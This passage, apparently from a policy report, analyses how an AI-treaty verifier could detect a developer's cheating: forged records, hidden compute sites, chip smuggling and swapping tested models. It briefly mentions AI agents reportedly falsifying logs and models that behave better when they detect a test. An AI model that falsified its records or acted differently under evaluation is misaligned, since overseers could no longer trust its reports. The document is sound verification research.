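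Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting the secrets by re-running segments in a data centre that both sides trust. They also propose that chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of their share of the weights, to give the verifier a record that the developer didn't write. They rate this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run an open problem. None of the experiments described here used a frontier model.

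### What a forgery costs in months

In the invented example, 300 skilled staff provide 3,600 person-months of work a year. If five of them spend a month forging sign-offs, messages and test transcripts, the developer loses 0.14% of that work. If progress is proportional to staff time, this delays the developer by about 0.02 months. Even ten people forging records all year would delay it by only about 0.4 months. Neither delay would deter a developer that expects to gain three months by hiding a result.

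Forging training records takes far more compute if the verifier can re-run the recorded training. In the best case for the verifier, the cheater has to do the computation it wanted to avoid. Skipping the safety procedure then saves no compute, and the cheater loses most of a gain that was already under 1.2 months a year.

If the verifier can repeat the test questions, a cheat that hides a test result needs a second version of the model that gives harmless answers and is consistent with the earlier saved versions. It must then maintain both models and keep the verifier from noticing the real one, which is close to running a hidden pipeline.

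For paper records, then, almost the whole price is the risk of discovery.

### The chance that a sample exposes a forgery

Let f be the share of records that are false, q the chance that the verifier recognises a false record when looking at it, and n the number of records in the sample. Each draw exposes the cheat with probability f × q. The cheat escapes only if every draw fails, so

chance of a find = 1 − (1 − fq)^n

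In the invented example, f is 2% and n is 100. The result depends heavily on q:

| q | Chance of a find from 100 records | Records needed for an 87% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 33% | about 500 |
| 0.02 | 4% | about 5,000 |

A q near 1 might suit training records that the verifier can re-run exactly, and 0.02 might suit sign-offs that nothing outside the developer's files could contradict. These are guesses, since nobody has measured q for an AI treaty. But the table shows why an inspection that looks thorough can achieve very little. A team that reads 100 well-forged sign-offs has a 4% chance of finding anything, and reading 200 would raise this only to about 8%.

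The cheat has some control over f. If it can hide the breach by falsifying 0.2% of its records instead of 2%, the chance of detection drops from 87% to 18%, even with q at 1. Hiding a single bad result might require changing only a handful of files. The verifier should therefore always check the few records on which a decision rests, such as the summary of the dangerous-capability tests, and randomly sample the rest.

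Xia and colleagues studied whether a verifier does better by focusing on records that look odd. Their system audits companies that adapt models for customers and samples more heavily from training steps with unusual figures. When the company cheated by changing the size of the training steps, the targeted audit took 49% less time than simple random sampling in one setting and 67% less in another. When the company skipped steps, which left the figures looking ordinary, the targeted audit took 38% longer. A careful forger will make its false records look ordinary, so some of the sample should always be random.

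The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, that the sample is small compared with the full set of records, makes little difference. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a verifier checks 10 of 200 steps, and 10 of the 200 are false. The exact chance of finding at least one false step is 40.9%, and the formula gives 40.1%.

It also assumes that the verifier recognizes each forgery independently of the others, and this assumption matters more. If one team uses one method, its forgeries may be all convincing or all obvious. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the verifier can recognize every forgery made with that method, and an 80% chance that it can recognize none. The average q is still 0.2, but the chance of a find from 100 records is 17%, not 33%. Drawing more records can't raise that chance above 20%, so the verifier needs a different kind of check to do better.

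All these figures also assume that the verifier chooses the sample after the developer has fixed the records. If a cheating developer knows beforehand which 100 records the verifier will request, it can make sure those are true, and the chance of detection is zero. If it learns the choice while it can still edit the records, it has to perfect only 100 forgeries instead of thousands. In Xia and colleagues' full design, a public source publishes the random numbers that decide the sample only after the developer has sealed its records, so neither side can steer the choice. An inspector who sends a list of files before the developer has committed to its records loses this protection.

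### North Korea's declaration of 1992

In 1992, North Korea gave a doubtful declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The country's inspection agreement took effect in April, and on 4 May it sent the agency an initial report on its nuclear material. North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, at a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

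Inspectors sampled the plutonium and waste that North Korea presented to them. By July the results no longer fitted the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The make-up of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and separating the plutonium leaves waste with a matching signature. But the plutonium and waste matched neither each other nor the stated history of the fuel.

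The agency's Director General explained the findings to the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). The waste indicated plutonium that North Korea hadn't declared, and the plutonium indicated waste that it hadn't shown. He compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match". The analysis also suggested several separation operations rather than one, but couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

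The agency looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it, while a few kilograms of the metal are no bigger than a fist. In September 1992 agency officials visited what they took to be a one-storey building. Satellite pictures from a third party later showed that it had a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At another apparent waste store, someone had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

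North Korea said the sites were military and wouldn't let the agency take samples there. In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's governing board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. The board based its finding on the refusal of access. The agency had not proved that the declaration was false.

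North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but kept restricting inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) says that in August North Korea offered to admit inspectors only to change the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. In May 1994 it began unloading the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside rods for measurement. The agency had hoped the measurements would show whether North Korea had removed any fuel in earlier years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the resulting loss irreversible.

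In June the agency suspended all its non-medical aid, and North Korea left the agency. In October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plants in return for help getting new power reactors. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency never managed to verify that the 1992 declaration was complete and correct.

Physical evidence exposed the problem within about two months of the start of inspections. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that anyone could have found it by reading the declaration alone. But the declaration helped, because the samples were suspicious only when compared with its specific claim about what had happened in 1990, and a vaguer claim would have been harder to contradict.

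A verifier of AI procedures would likewise want a detailed account that the developer commits to early, along with measurements that the verifier makes independently. The nearest equivalents to the nuclear samples are the model's weights, re-run on computers that the verifier trusts, and the electricity that the chips used. No comparable measurement can check a sign-off sheet for a safety review. The developer could also destroy the evidence, as North Korea did by unloading the reactor, so an agreement would need to treat deleting saved model versions as a breach.

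Early detection had limited effect. North Korea's penalty was mostly losing some technical aid, and the settlement that followed offered it new reactors.

### Whether AI helps the forger or the verifier

A language model can write thousands of staff messages and meeting notes that fit one false story, and it is less likely than a tired employee to get a date wrong. In the invented example, using one might cut the work of forgery from five person-months to a few days. This saving hardly matters, because the forgery delayed progress by only 0.02 months even without AI. It matters more that the forgeries would contain fewer mistakes, which lowers q, and that fewer people would need to know about them. There were also reports in 2026 of AI agents falsifying logs, so a false record doesn't necessarily mean that a person decided to cheat.

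AI also makes it easier to look for contradictions. A human inspector might compare a suspicious message with three other records, while a model could compare it with every record that mentions the same people, dates or test runs. Suppose each comparison independently has a 5% chance of exposing a false message. Three comparisons give a q of 14%, and ten give 40%. If 2% of messages are false and the verifier samples 100, the chance of exposing at least one rises from 25% to 55%. The verifier can also have the model read all the messages instead of a sample.

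A cheating developer with similar tools can run the same comparisons before handing anything over, and rewrite its forgeries until no contradictions remain. Commitments would prevent this. If the developer has to send the verifier a hash of its records every day, it can't correct Monday's messages after something unexpected happens on Thursday. Commitments therefore matter more once both sides have AI. AI-written forgeries are less of a threat to re-running, since fluent text doesn't help to produce weights that pass the calculation, although a capable model might help engineers find a shortcut.

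Reading everything also turns up many innocent mistakes. The agency's Director General told the Security Council that errors in countries' nuclear reports were common and that closer investigation normally resolved them. If 1% of an honest developer's records contain a slip, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a model that reads all 10,000 records will find about 100. A verifier that treated each slip as evidence of cheating would soon lose the developer's cooperation and the confidence of other states. The verifier needs staff and time to ask about each one, as the agency did for months in North Korea, where its inquiries explained some of the smaller discrepancies but not the larger ones.

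## Pricing a hidden second operation

If the verifier can re-run training and repeat the tests, a developer that wants to hide a dangerous model has to keep a second model that the verifier never sees. In a hidden pipeline, the developer keeps that model, and the chips and people behind it, outside what the agreement covers. This costs far more than forging paperwork, but the money matters less to a state than one might expect.

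### What a hidden pipeline needs

To price the second operation, we assume the invented developer owns 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. An agreement has halted its work on new models for a year. The developer wants a hidden site where it can still make three months of progress in that year, a quarter of its normal speed.

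The number of chips a hidden site needs depends on how research speed responds to compute. If speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a quarter of the speed takes a sixteenth of the chips, or about 31,000. *Plan A*, a list of open research questions from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, gives a steeper guess for a period when AI drives AI research. It puts progress at six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, a quarter of the speed takes about a sixth of the chips, or 84,000.

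| Need | Amount in the example | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 31,000 to 84,000 H100-equivalents | $0.6 billion to $4.2 billion |
| Power and cooling | 44 to 118 megawatts | $30 million to $80 million a year for electricity |
| Staff | 50 of the developer's 300 | $50 million a year, at $1 million each |
| Data | A copy of what the developer already holds | A few hard drives |
| A way to use the result | A small group of users with a cover story | Part of the three months gained |

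The price per chip varies with the model and the seller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American smuggling indictment works out to about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Smugglers charge more, and one broker's order of 2,400 chips cost $120 million, or $50,000 each.

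An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. The larger version of the hidden site would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, a study of what an open national project could build, assumes that hardware makes up about 80% of the total cost of ownership. Everything else would then add about a quarter to the price of the chips, and the most expensive version would cost a little over $5 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

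The data costs almost nothing because the developer already has it. The hidden site could also start from a copy of the declared model's weights, which would fit on a single disk. A cheating developer that only wants to run or lightly retrain a model it already has needs far fewer chips than the table lists.

A hidden model may be harder to use than to produce. If the developer uses it to improve public products, those products will show a gain in ability that the declared training can't explain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including tests for such unexplained gains. A company couldn't quietly sell access to a hidden model, though an intelligence service could use one without drawing attention.

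These estimates apply only if the agreement has stopped the declared work. If it only requires procedures, the developer can keep using all its declared chips and staff, and the hidden site is not worth building. The site's chips would add 6% to 17% to the developer's compute and gain it 0.4 to 1.5 months a year, but moving 50 of its 300 skilled staff there would set it back about two months.

### What chip smuggling shows about hiding hardware

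Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. The hidden site in the example would need 5% to 13% of that median number.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. The weak point is the share of smuggling that outsiders detect. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25%, partly by analogy with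 tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

The estimate is good evidence that a determined buyer can acquire hardware on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported that people with knowledge of US investigations didn't believe any organised network could supply one country with more than 100,000 restricted chips. Prosecutors have since accused employees of a single server maker, Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth, which Epoch AI puts at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through universities, Southeast Asian middlemen and others.

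Smuggling is weaker evidence about whether a state can hide chips from inspectors after they arrive. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise them, and nobody with a right of entry was searching for them. The chips went to many separate customers rather than one secret project. Just two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Large flows came to light, although often after the chips had gone.

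A state that cheats on a treaty might not need to smuggle chips. It could set them aside from its own factories, buy them lawfully before the agreement begins, or rent them. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use through the cloud, which US rules generally permit. Renting avoids a conspicuous building at home, but the chips' owner has a record of the customer.

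### Counting the chips and their work

Compute accounting is the main defence against a hidden site. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by advisers to the United Nations, calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification because frontier AI can't do without it. Scher writes that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

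The verifier first estimates how many chips could be in a hidden site. It takes the number that factories have made, then subtracts those that inspectors have seen in declared data centres and those that have worn out. A similar comparison was made for Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which raised the suspicion that the other 50,000 or so had gone to China. The gap didn't prove this, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them did.

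The verifier must then account for what the declared chips did, because a cheat could run secret work on them without a hidden site. If the verifier can't explain 6% of the work that the hypothetical developer's 500,000 chips could have done, that gap equals the work the smaller hidden site could do. Electricity readings alone probably won't get the error below 6%, because legitimate software varies so much in efficiency.

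*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the compute that went into a model or the split between training and serving customers, wouldn't be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. A verifier also needs to know what the work was.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire between a data centre and the outside world to compute a hash of all the information that passes. Later, an auditor could pick some of those hashes and demand the original data, which would go to a facility that checks it without revealing it to the other side. A gateway device would remove signals that a cheat might hide in the traffic and that hashes can't expose. The aim is to make it infeasible to send the results of undisclosed work out through those wires. Guards and searches would still matter because an employee could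 carry out a disk.

### How much hardware might escape

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what a determined state could hide. Its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit.

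The project's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China and the United States carry out their plans competently. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the covert project.

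The hidden operation's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and about 7% of the world's stock at that time. They are a small share in the scenario only because the authors expect far more chips to exist by the time it takes place. The hidden operation would have three times the compute of the entire hypothetical developer.

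*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simpler version of the estimate. In it, the two countries trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a covert project with the remaining 1.5% needs more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so he is not an outside judge of it. The decade estimate also depends on the same group's sixfold-slowdown guess. That guess, extended to a project with 1.5% of the world's compute, implies progress about 26 times slower than with all of it. Gan's square-root assumption implies progress only about eight times slower.

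The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Some readers objected that the estimated compute is large in absolute terms. One pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might match the processing power of more than a million human brains, which would be plenty for a secret superintelligence if someone found algorithms as efficient as the brain's. A member of the project replied that algorithms would spread to a covert project but chips wouldn't, which is why the plan lets compute grow while holding back progress in algorithms.

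MIRI's researchers, whose draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, have also answered the objection that states would cheat. Scher and colleagues would look for covert projects using supply-chain records, power monitoring, satellite and other intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They would punish a covert project with sanctions first and allow limited military strikes as a last resort. One of the team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects the number to shrink as chips wear out.

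At the low end of that guess, 10,000 hidden chips would give the hypothetical developer between 0.6 and 1.7 months of progress a year. At the high end, 500,000 would equal its entire declared operation. A verifier that can't tell which number is closer to the truth can't tell whether the agreement is deterring anyone.

MIRI's answer also relies on governments being afraid. Its researchers argue that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks and be ready to use force. That may be right for the treaty they have in mind, but it applies poorly to a clause on unproven safety procedures, because no government would bomb a data centre over skipped red-teaming. The states most likely to sign such a clause don't share MIRI's fears, and they would probably not accept the searches that make a hidden site expensive.

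### Better algorithms and scattered training

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer chips. If they reach everyone, the cheat's advantage over its rivals hardly changes, because a hidden site with a sixteenth of the compute keeps the same share. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of dangerous capability falls. Chip prices for a given amount of computing fall by about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed each year, a hidden project that cost $1 billion today would cost about $15 million in four years. An agreement meant to stop a particular dangerous capability would become much easier to break.

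The research itself may need little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out around half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at large scale, and testing them at that scale takes many more chips, which makes a serious project easier to notice.

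Scher and colleagues would therefore ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites and prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. At the chip speed Epoch AI assumed for its national project, 16 H100s would need about a year and a half to reach that limit. The limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

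Critics of the AI Futures Project think it underrates the danger from algorithms. One commenter predicted that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted severe restrictions on sharing research. Another saw a problem with this remedy, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the method and could each run it in secret. Whichever of them is right, compute accounting works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of compute.

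Scattering the chips makes each site less conspicuous. The smaller hidden pipeline could occupy about 300 sites of 100 chips each, and each site would draw around 140 kilowatts, no more than a large office building. But the cheat would need people to run every site, and would need more chips because slow links between sites waste computing power.

So far, decentralising training has severely reduced performance. The largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used proper AI chips in different places. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A state could hardly organise that in secret. A few dozen medium-sized data centres are a more realistic worry, and research that makes the links between them more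 efficient would make hiding easier. Scher lists decentralised training among the research that an agreement might have to prohibit because it would undermine verification.

### Iraq's second programme

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the form that bombs need, and kept it hidden for most of the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors came to its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check its declared reactor fuel, which was always there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were developing enrichment equipment in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, and Iraq was building a full-scale plant at Tarmiya and a twin at Ash Sharqat.

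Iraq's main method of enriching uranium relied on huge electromagnets. The United States had used it in the 1940s and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were watching for it. According to David Kay, who led some of the early inspections, the plant at Tarmiya got its electricity through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away, so from the air it didn't look like a plant that needed much power. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later learned that the programme had used about twenty.

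After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council required it to declare its weapons programmes and admit inspectors. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the magnets, and American satellites photographed crews moving large round objects. In late June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in early July.

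Estimates of the cost of Iraq's secret nuclear program run from several billion dollars to about $10 billion, and thousands of people took part. Even so, Iraq had not produced enough material for a single bomb. Hiding the program had forced it to use a slow, wasteful method, much as a hidden AI site would have to manage with a fraction of the chips. But the cost didn't deter Iraq, and routine inspection of its declared fuel could not have revealed the rest of the program. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's military defeat, with a defector's help and the right to search anywhere. An AI verifier would have one advantage that the IAEA lacked, because nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and it could count them as they leave.

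Iraq also tried a cheaper route. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it started a crash programme to extract bomb material from the declared reactor fuel. Inspectors came every six months, so Iraq planned to remove the fuel after one visit and process it before they could react. Inspectors found everything still in place that November, and the bombing stopped the plan two months later. This route needed no new enrichment plant because Iraq already had the fuel and could predict the inspections. A developer that ran a forbidden model in a declared data centre would save money in the same way.

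### Showing one thing and using another

Volkswagen kept up a cheap deception of this kind for about seven years. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in laboratories, where cars ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including roughly half a million in the United States.

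Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions tests but failed an independent one. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW generally met it. The work cost less than $100,000. When Californian and federal regulators investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its new models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. Its total bill, including repairs, buybacks and lawsuits, has passed €30 billion.

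L in the deterrence formula was enormous, but the deception went ahead. The software cost little to write, and the chance of discovery must have looked close to zero until somebody measured cars in use.

Chip smugglers have used a simpler substitution, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the US House science committee. When they learn that an inspection is coming, they copy the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other servers, so the inspector counts the right number of machines with the right labels. Russian officials made a similar substitution with athletes' urine samples.

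An AI developer could do the equivalent by presenting one model for testing and using another. A test result applies only to the weights tested. If the verifier can't establish that those weights are the ones in use, the procedure may protect nobody, even if it works perfectly. Switching models takes minutes and needs no extra chips, so checking the model's identity matters as much as testing it.

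*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes how such a check might start. The developer would send at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model and to the software around it, such as its instructions and tools. The software matters because the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or with internet access. The independent body would approve each system before anyone used it, even inside the company.

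The verifier would then have to check that the developer actually runs the approved version. It could draw answers at random from the traffic recorded by the devices on the data centre's wires, re-run the questions on the approved version and see whether the answers agree. If an unapproved model produced 10% of the answers, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99% of the time. The most worrying use, by a small internal team working on the next model, would be harder to find. If that team were the unapproved model's only users and it produced 0.1% of the answers, a sample of 50 would include one only 5% of the time, and the verifier would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance.

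An identity check would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the car in the laboratory and the car on the road had the same software. The equivalent in AI is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. To catch this, a verifier has to look at the model's behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars. It could use the answers it samples to check the model's identity, if the agreement lets it read them for dangerous behaviour as well as compare them.

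### What procedural checks add

A party that cheats will look for the cheapest way to get what it wants, so a check helps only if it blocks that route or makes it more expensive. The table covers the case of a developer that has found a dangerous capability in a new model and wants to use the model anyway.

| Checks in force | Cheapest way to use the model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use it openly | Nothing |
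| Compute accounting only | Run it in a declared data centre and log it as an approved model | Almost nothing |
| Procedural checks only | Have the verifier test an approved model, and run the other on chips that nobody counts | The use of some spare chips |
| Both, with identity checks | Run it at a hidden site | From millions of dollars to run the model, to billions to keep developing it |

Compute accounting is the main safeguard against hidden sites, since a test on a declared model reveals nothing about chips in another building. Procedural checks matter inside declared sites, where a developer could otherwise report its chips accurately and still run a model that no one had tested. Neither kind of check alone adds much to the cost of cheating, so it is misleading to credit procedural checks with the full cost of a hidden pipeline. They impose that cost only where the verifier can already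 count chips well.

Even with every check in force, the table applies only to a developer that already knows what its model can do. One that only suspects a problem can run the required test without trying to find it, then use the model with the verifier's approval. The money a verifier spends on counting chips does nothing to prevent this.

The added cost does not necessarily come from the unproven procedure. A treaty could stop developers from substituting undeclared models by requiring them to register every model and prove which one is running, without requiring any safety procedure. If the treaty also requires a test whose result can trigger a limit, the identity check stops a developer from escaping that limit by swapping models. A procedure with no such result, such as a fixed amount of refusal training, adds no limit for the identity check to enforce.

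Procedures also tie up people. If the clause requires 20 named specialists to carry out the tests in person, the hypothetical developer can't send those 20 to a hidden site, and has to choose the 50 people it needs there from the remaining 280. That is a small obstacle for a large developer, but it could be a serious one in a state where only a few dozen people can train a frontier model.

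## Estimating the risk from insiders

The specialists who run the tests an agreement requires are also potential witnesses to cheating. A party that cheats can buy chips and prepare false records, but it can't be certain that everyone who knows about them will keep quiet. The risk depends on how many people know, how likely each is to talk, and whether others believe them in time to act.

### What a written rule gives a witness

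Suppose a tester at the invented developer learns that her company ran only one round of dangerous-capability tests on a new model. If no rule sets the number of rounds, she can report only her opinion that one was too few, and her manager can reply that experts disagree. If the agreement requires two rounds, she can describe the breach in a sentence, and the verifier can ask to see the second set of results.

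Without such a rule, she may have nothing illegal to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that a company can release a model in violation of its own safety policy, at clear risk to the public, without breaking any law. She could report a danger instead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) looks at how whistleblower law would apply inside a government-led project to build AI that matches humans at most tasks. US law protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but experts disagree about how serious AI's dangers are and when they will arrive, so a witness may struggle to meet that test. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

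With a procedure clause, the witness doesn't have to make this argument. Once a country has written the clause into its own law, she only has to show that the step didn't happen, which is equally easy whether or not the step is useful. This is the strongest way insiders support the case for checking unproven procedures.

An employee also has to want to report a skipped step. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons. An employee who thinks a step is pointless has little moral reason to risk her career by reporting that it was skipped. She would probably be quicker to report that her company had buried evidence that its AI helped with bioweapons than that it had skipped an hour of red-teaming.

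Staff can also recognise breaches of rules that don't involve unproven procedures. A ban on running unregistered models, for example, gives them just as clear a breach to report.

Scher suggests two cheap ways to make rules more useful to witnesses. Inspectors could teach researchers what the agreement forbids and where to report a breach. The agreement could also require developers to submit regular statements of compliance, each signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A cheating developer would then have to deceive the signatories or let them in on the secret, though Scher doubts this would stop a highly competent one.

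### How many people would know

The contributor lists that developers publish with their models give a rough idea of how many people could know about a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Counting only "core contributors" gave 85, 222 and 712. Developers define these groups differently, and the GPT-4 count leaves out the Microsoft staff who built the infrastructure. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the counts are historical. The invented developer's 300 skilled staff therefore seems a reasonable number, perhaps a low one.

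Most contributors would never learn of a breach, though, because each works on a small part of the model. Who finds out depends on the kind of breach. Baker and colleagues expect a false declaration about a known model to involve the researchers who did the work, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped fool the verifier's equipment. A hidden data centre would involve many more people, including builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

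An electrician at a hidden data centre may not realise there is anything to report, since it looks like any other data centre from the inside. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees confidentially check the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. The electrician could then discover that his workplace is missing from the list of declared sites.

Some kinds of cheating need rare skills. A state trying to defeat security features built into chips would probably want specialists in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that only a handful of American groups do such work very well, and that they all know each other. The academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including students. A verifier could identify most of these researchers and offer each a private way to report attempts to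 recruit them for cheating, though a state might train its own specialists in secret.

### The chance that someone talks

Let p be the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, N the number of people who know it, and t the number of years. If people decide independently of each other,

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Suppose p is 0.1%, so that one person in a thousand leaks each year, and the cheat has to keep the secret for two years. If 300 people know, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.999^600, or 55%, so the chance of a leak is 45%. If 30 people know, the chance of a leak is 6%.

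A leak helps the verifier only if someone believes it in time. If we guess that one leak in three is believed in time, the chances fall to 15% and 2%. Allowing for the possibility that a second person leaks after the first has failed raises the 15% to 18%.

The formula simplifies a model from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that huge scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come apart long ago. His version is

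chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

With the same inputs, it gives 40% for 300 people and 6% for 30. The two versions differ for large groups because the bracketed term in Grimes's formula can never exceed 1, which caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. Under his formula, even a million conspirators would have a 37% chance of avoiding a leak in the first year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time each did. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. Frederic Whitehurst exposed faulty forensic science at the FBI, which had known of the problems for about six years.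 Grimes's values of p range from 0.0004% to 0.025% a year, so the 0.1% used above is four times his highest figure. The table shows how much the choice of p matters over two years.

| People who know | p = 0.0004% | p = 0.025% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, who forge paper records | 0.004% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30, a small vetted team | 0.02% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 50, the researchers at the hidden site | 0.04% | 2.4% | 10% |
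| 300, all the skilled staff | 0.2% | 14% | 45% |

Grimes chose inputs to make p low. He counted everyone at the institution as a conspirator, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer could have known about the surveillance. For the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff. If only the 28 analysts who compared hair samples had known, the same calculation would give a p of 0.44% and a 93% chance of a leak among 300 people.

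Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises a problem in the opposite direction. All three of the secrets Grimes studied came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so his sample may make leaks look more common than they are. Three very different cases also provide little basis for an average. Grimes acknowledged that his choice of cases might bias the estimate, but thought his cautious inputs more than made up for it. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) was harsher, calling his values "completely unsupportable".

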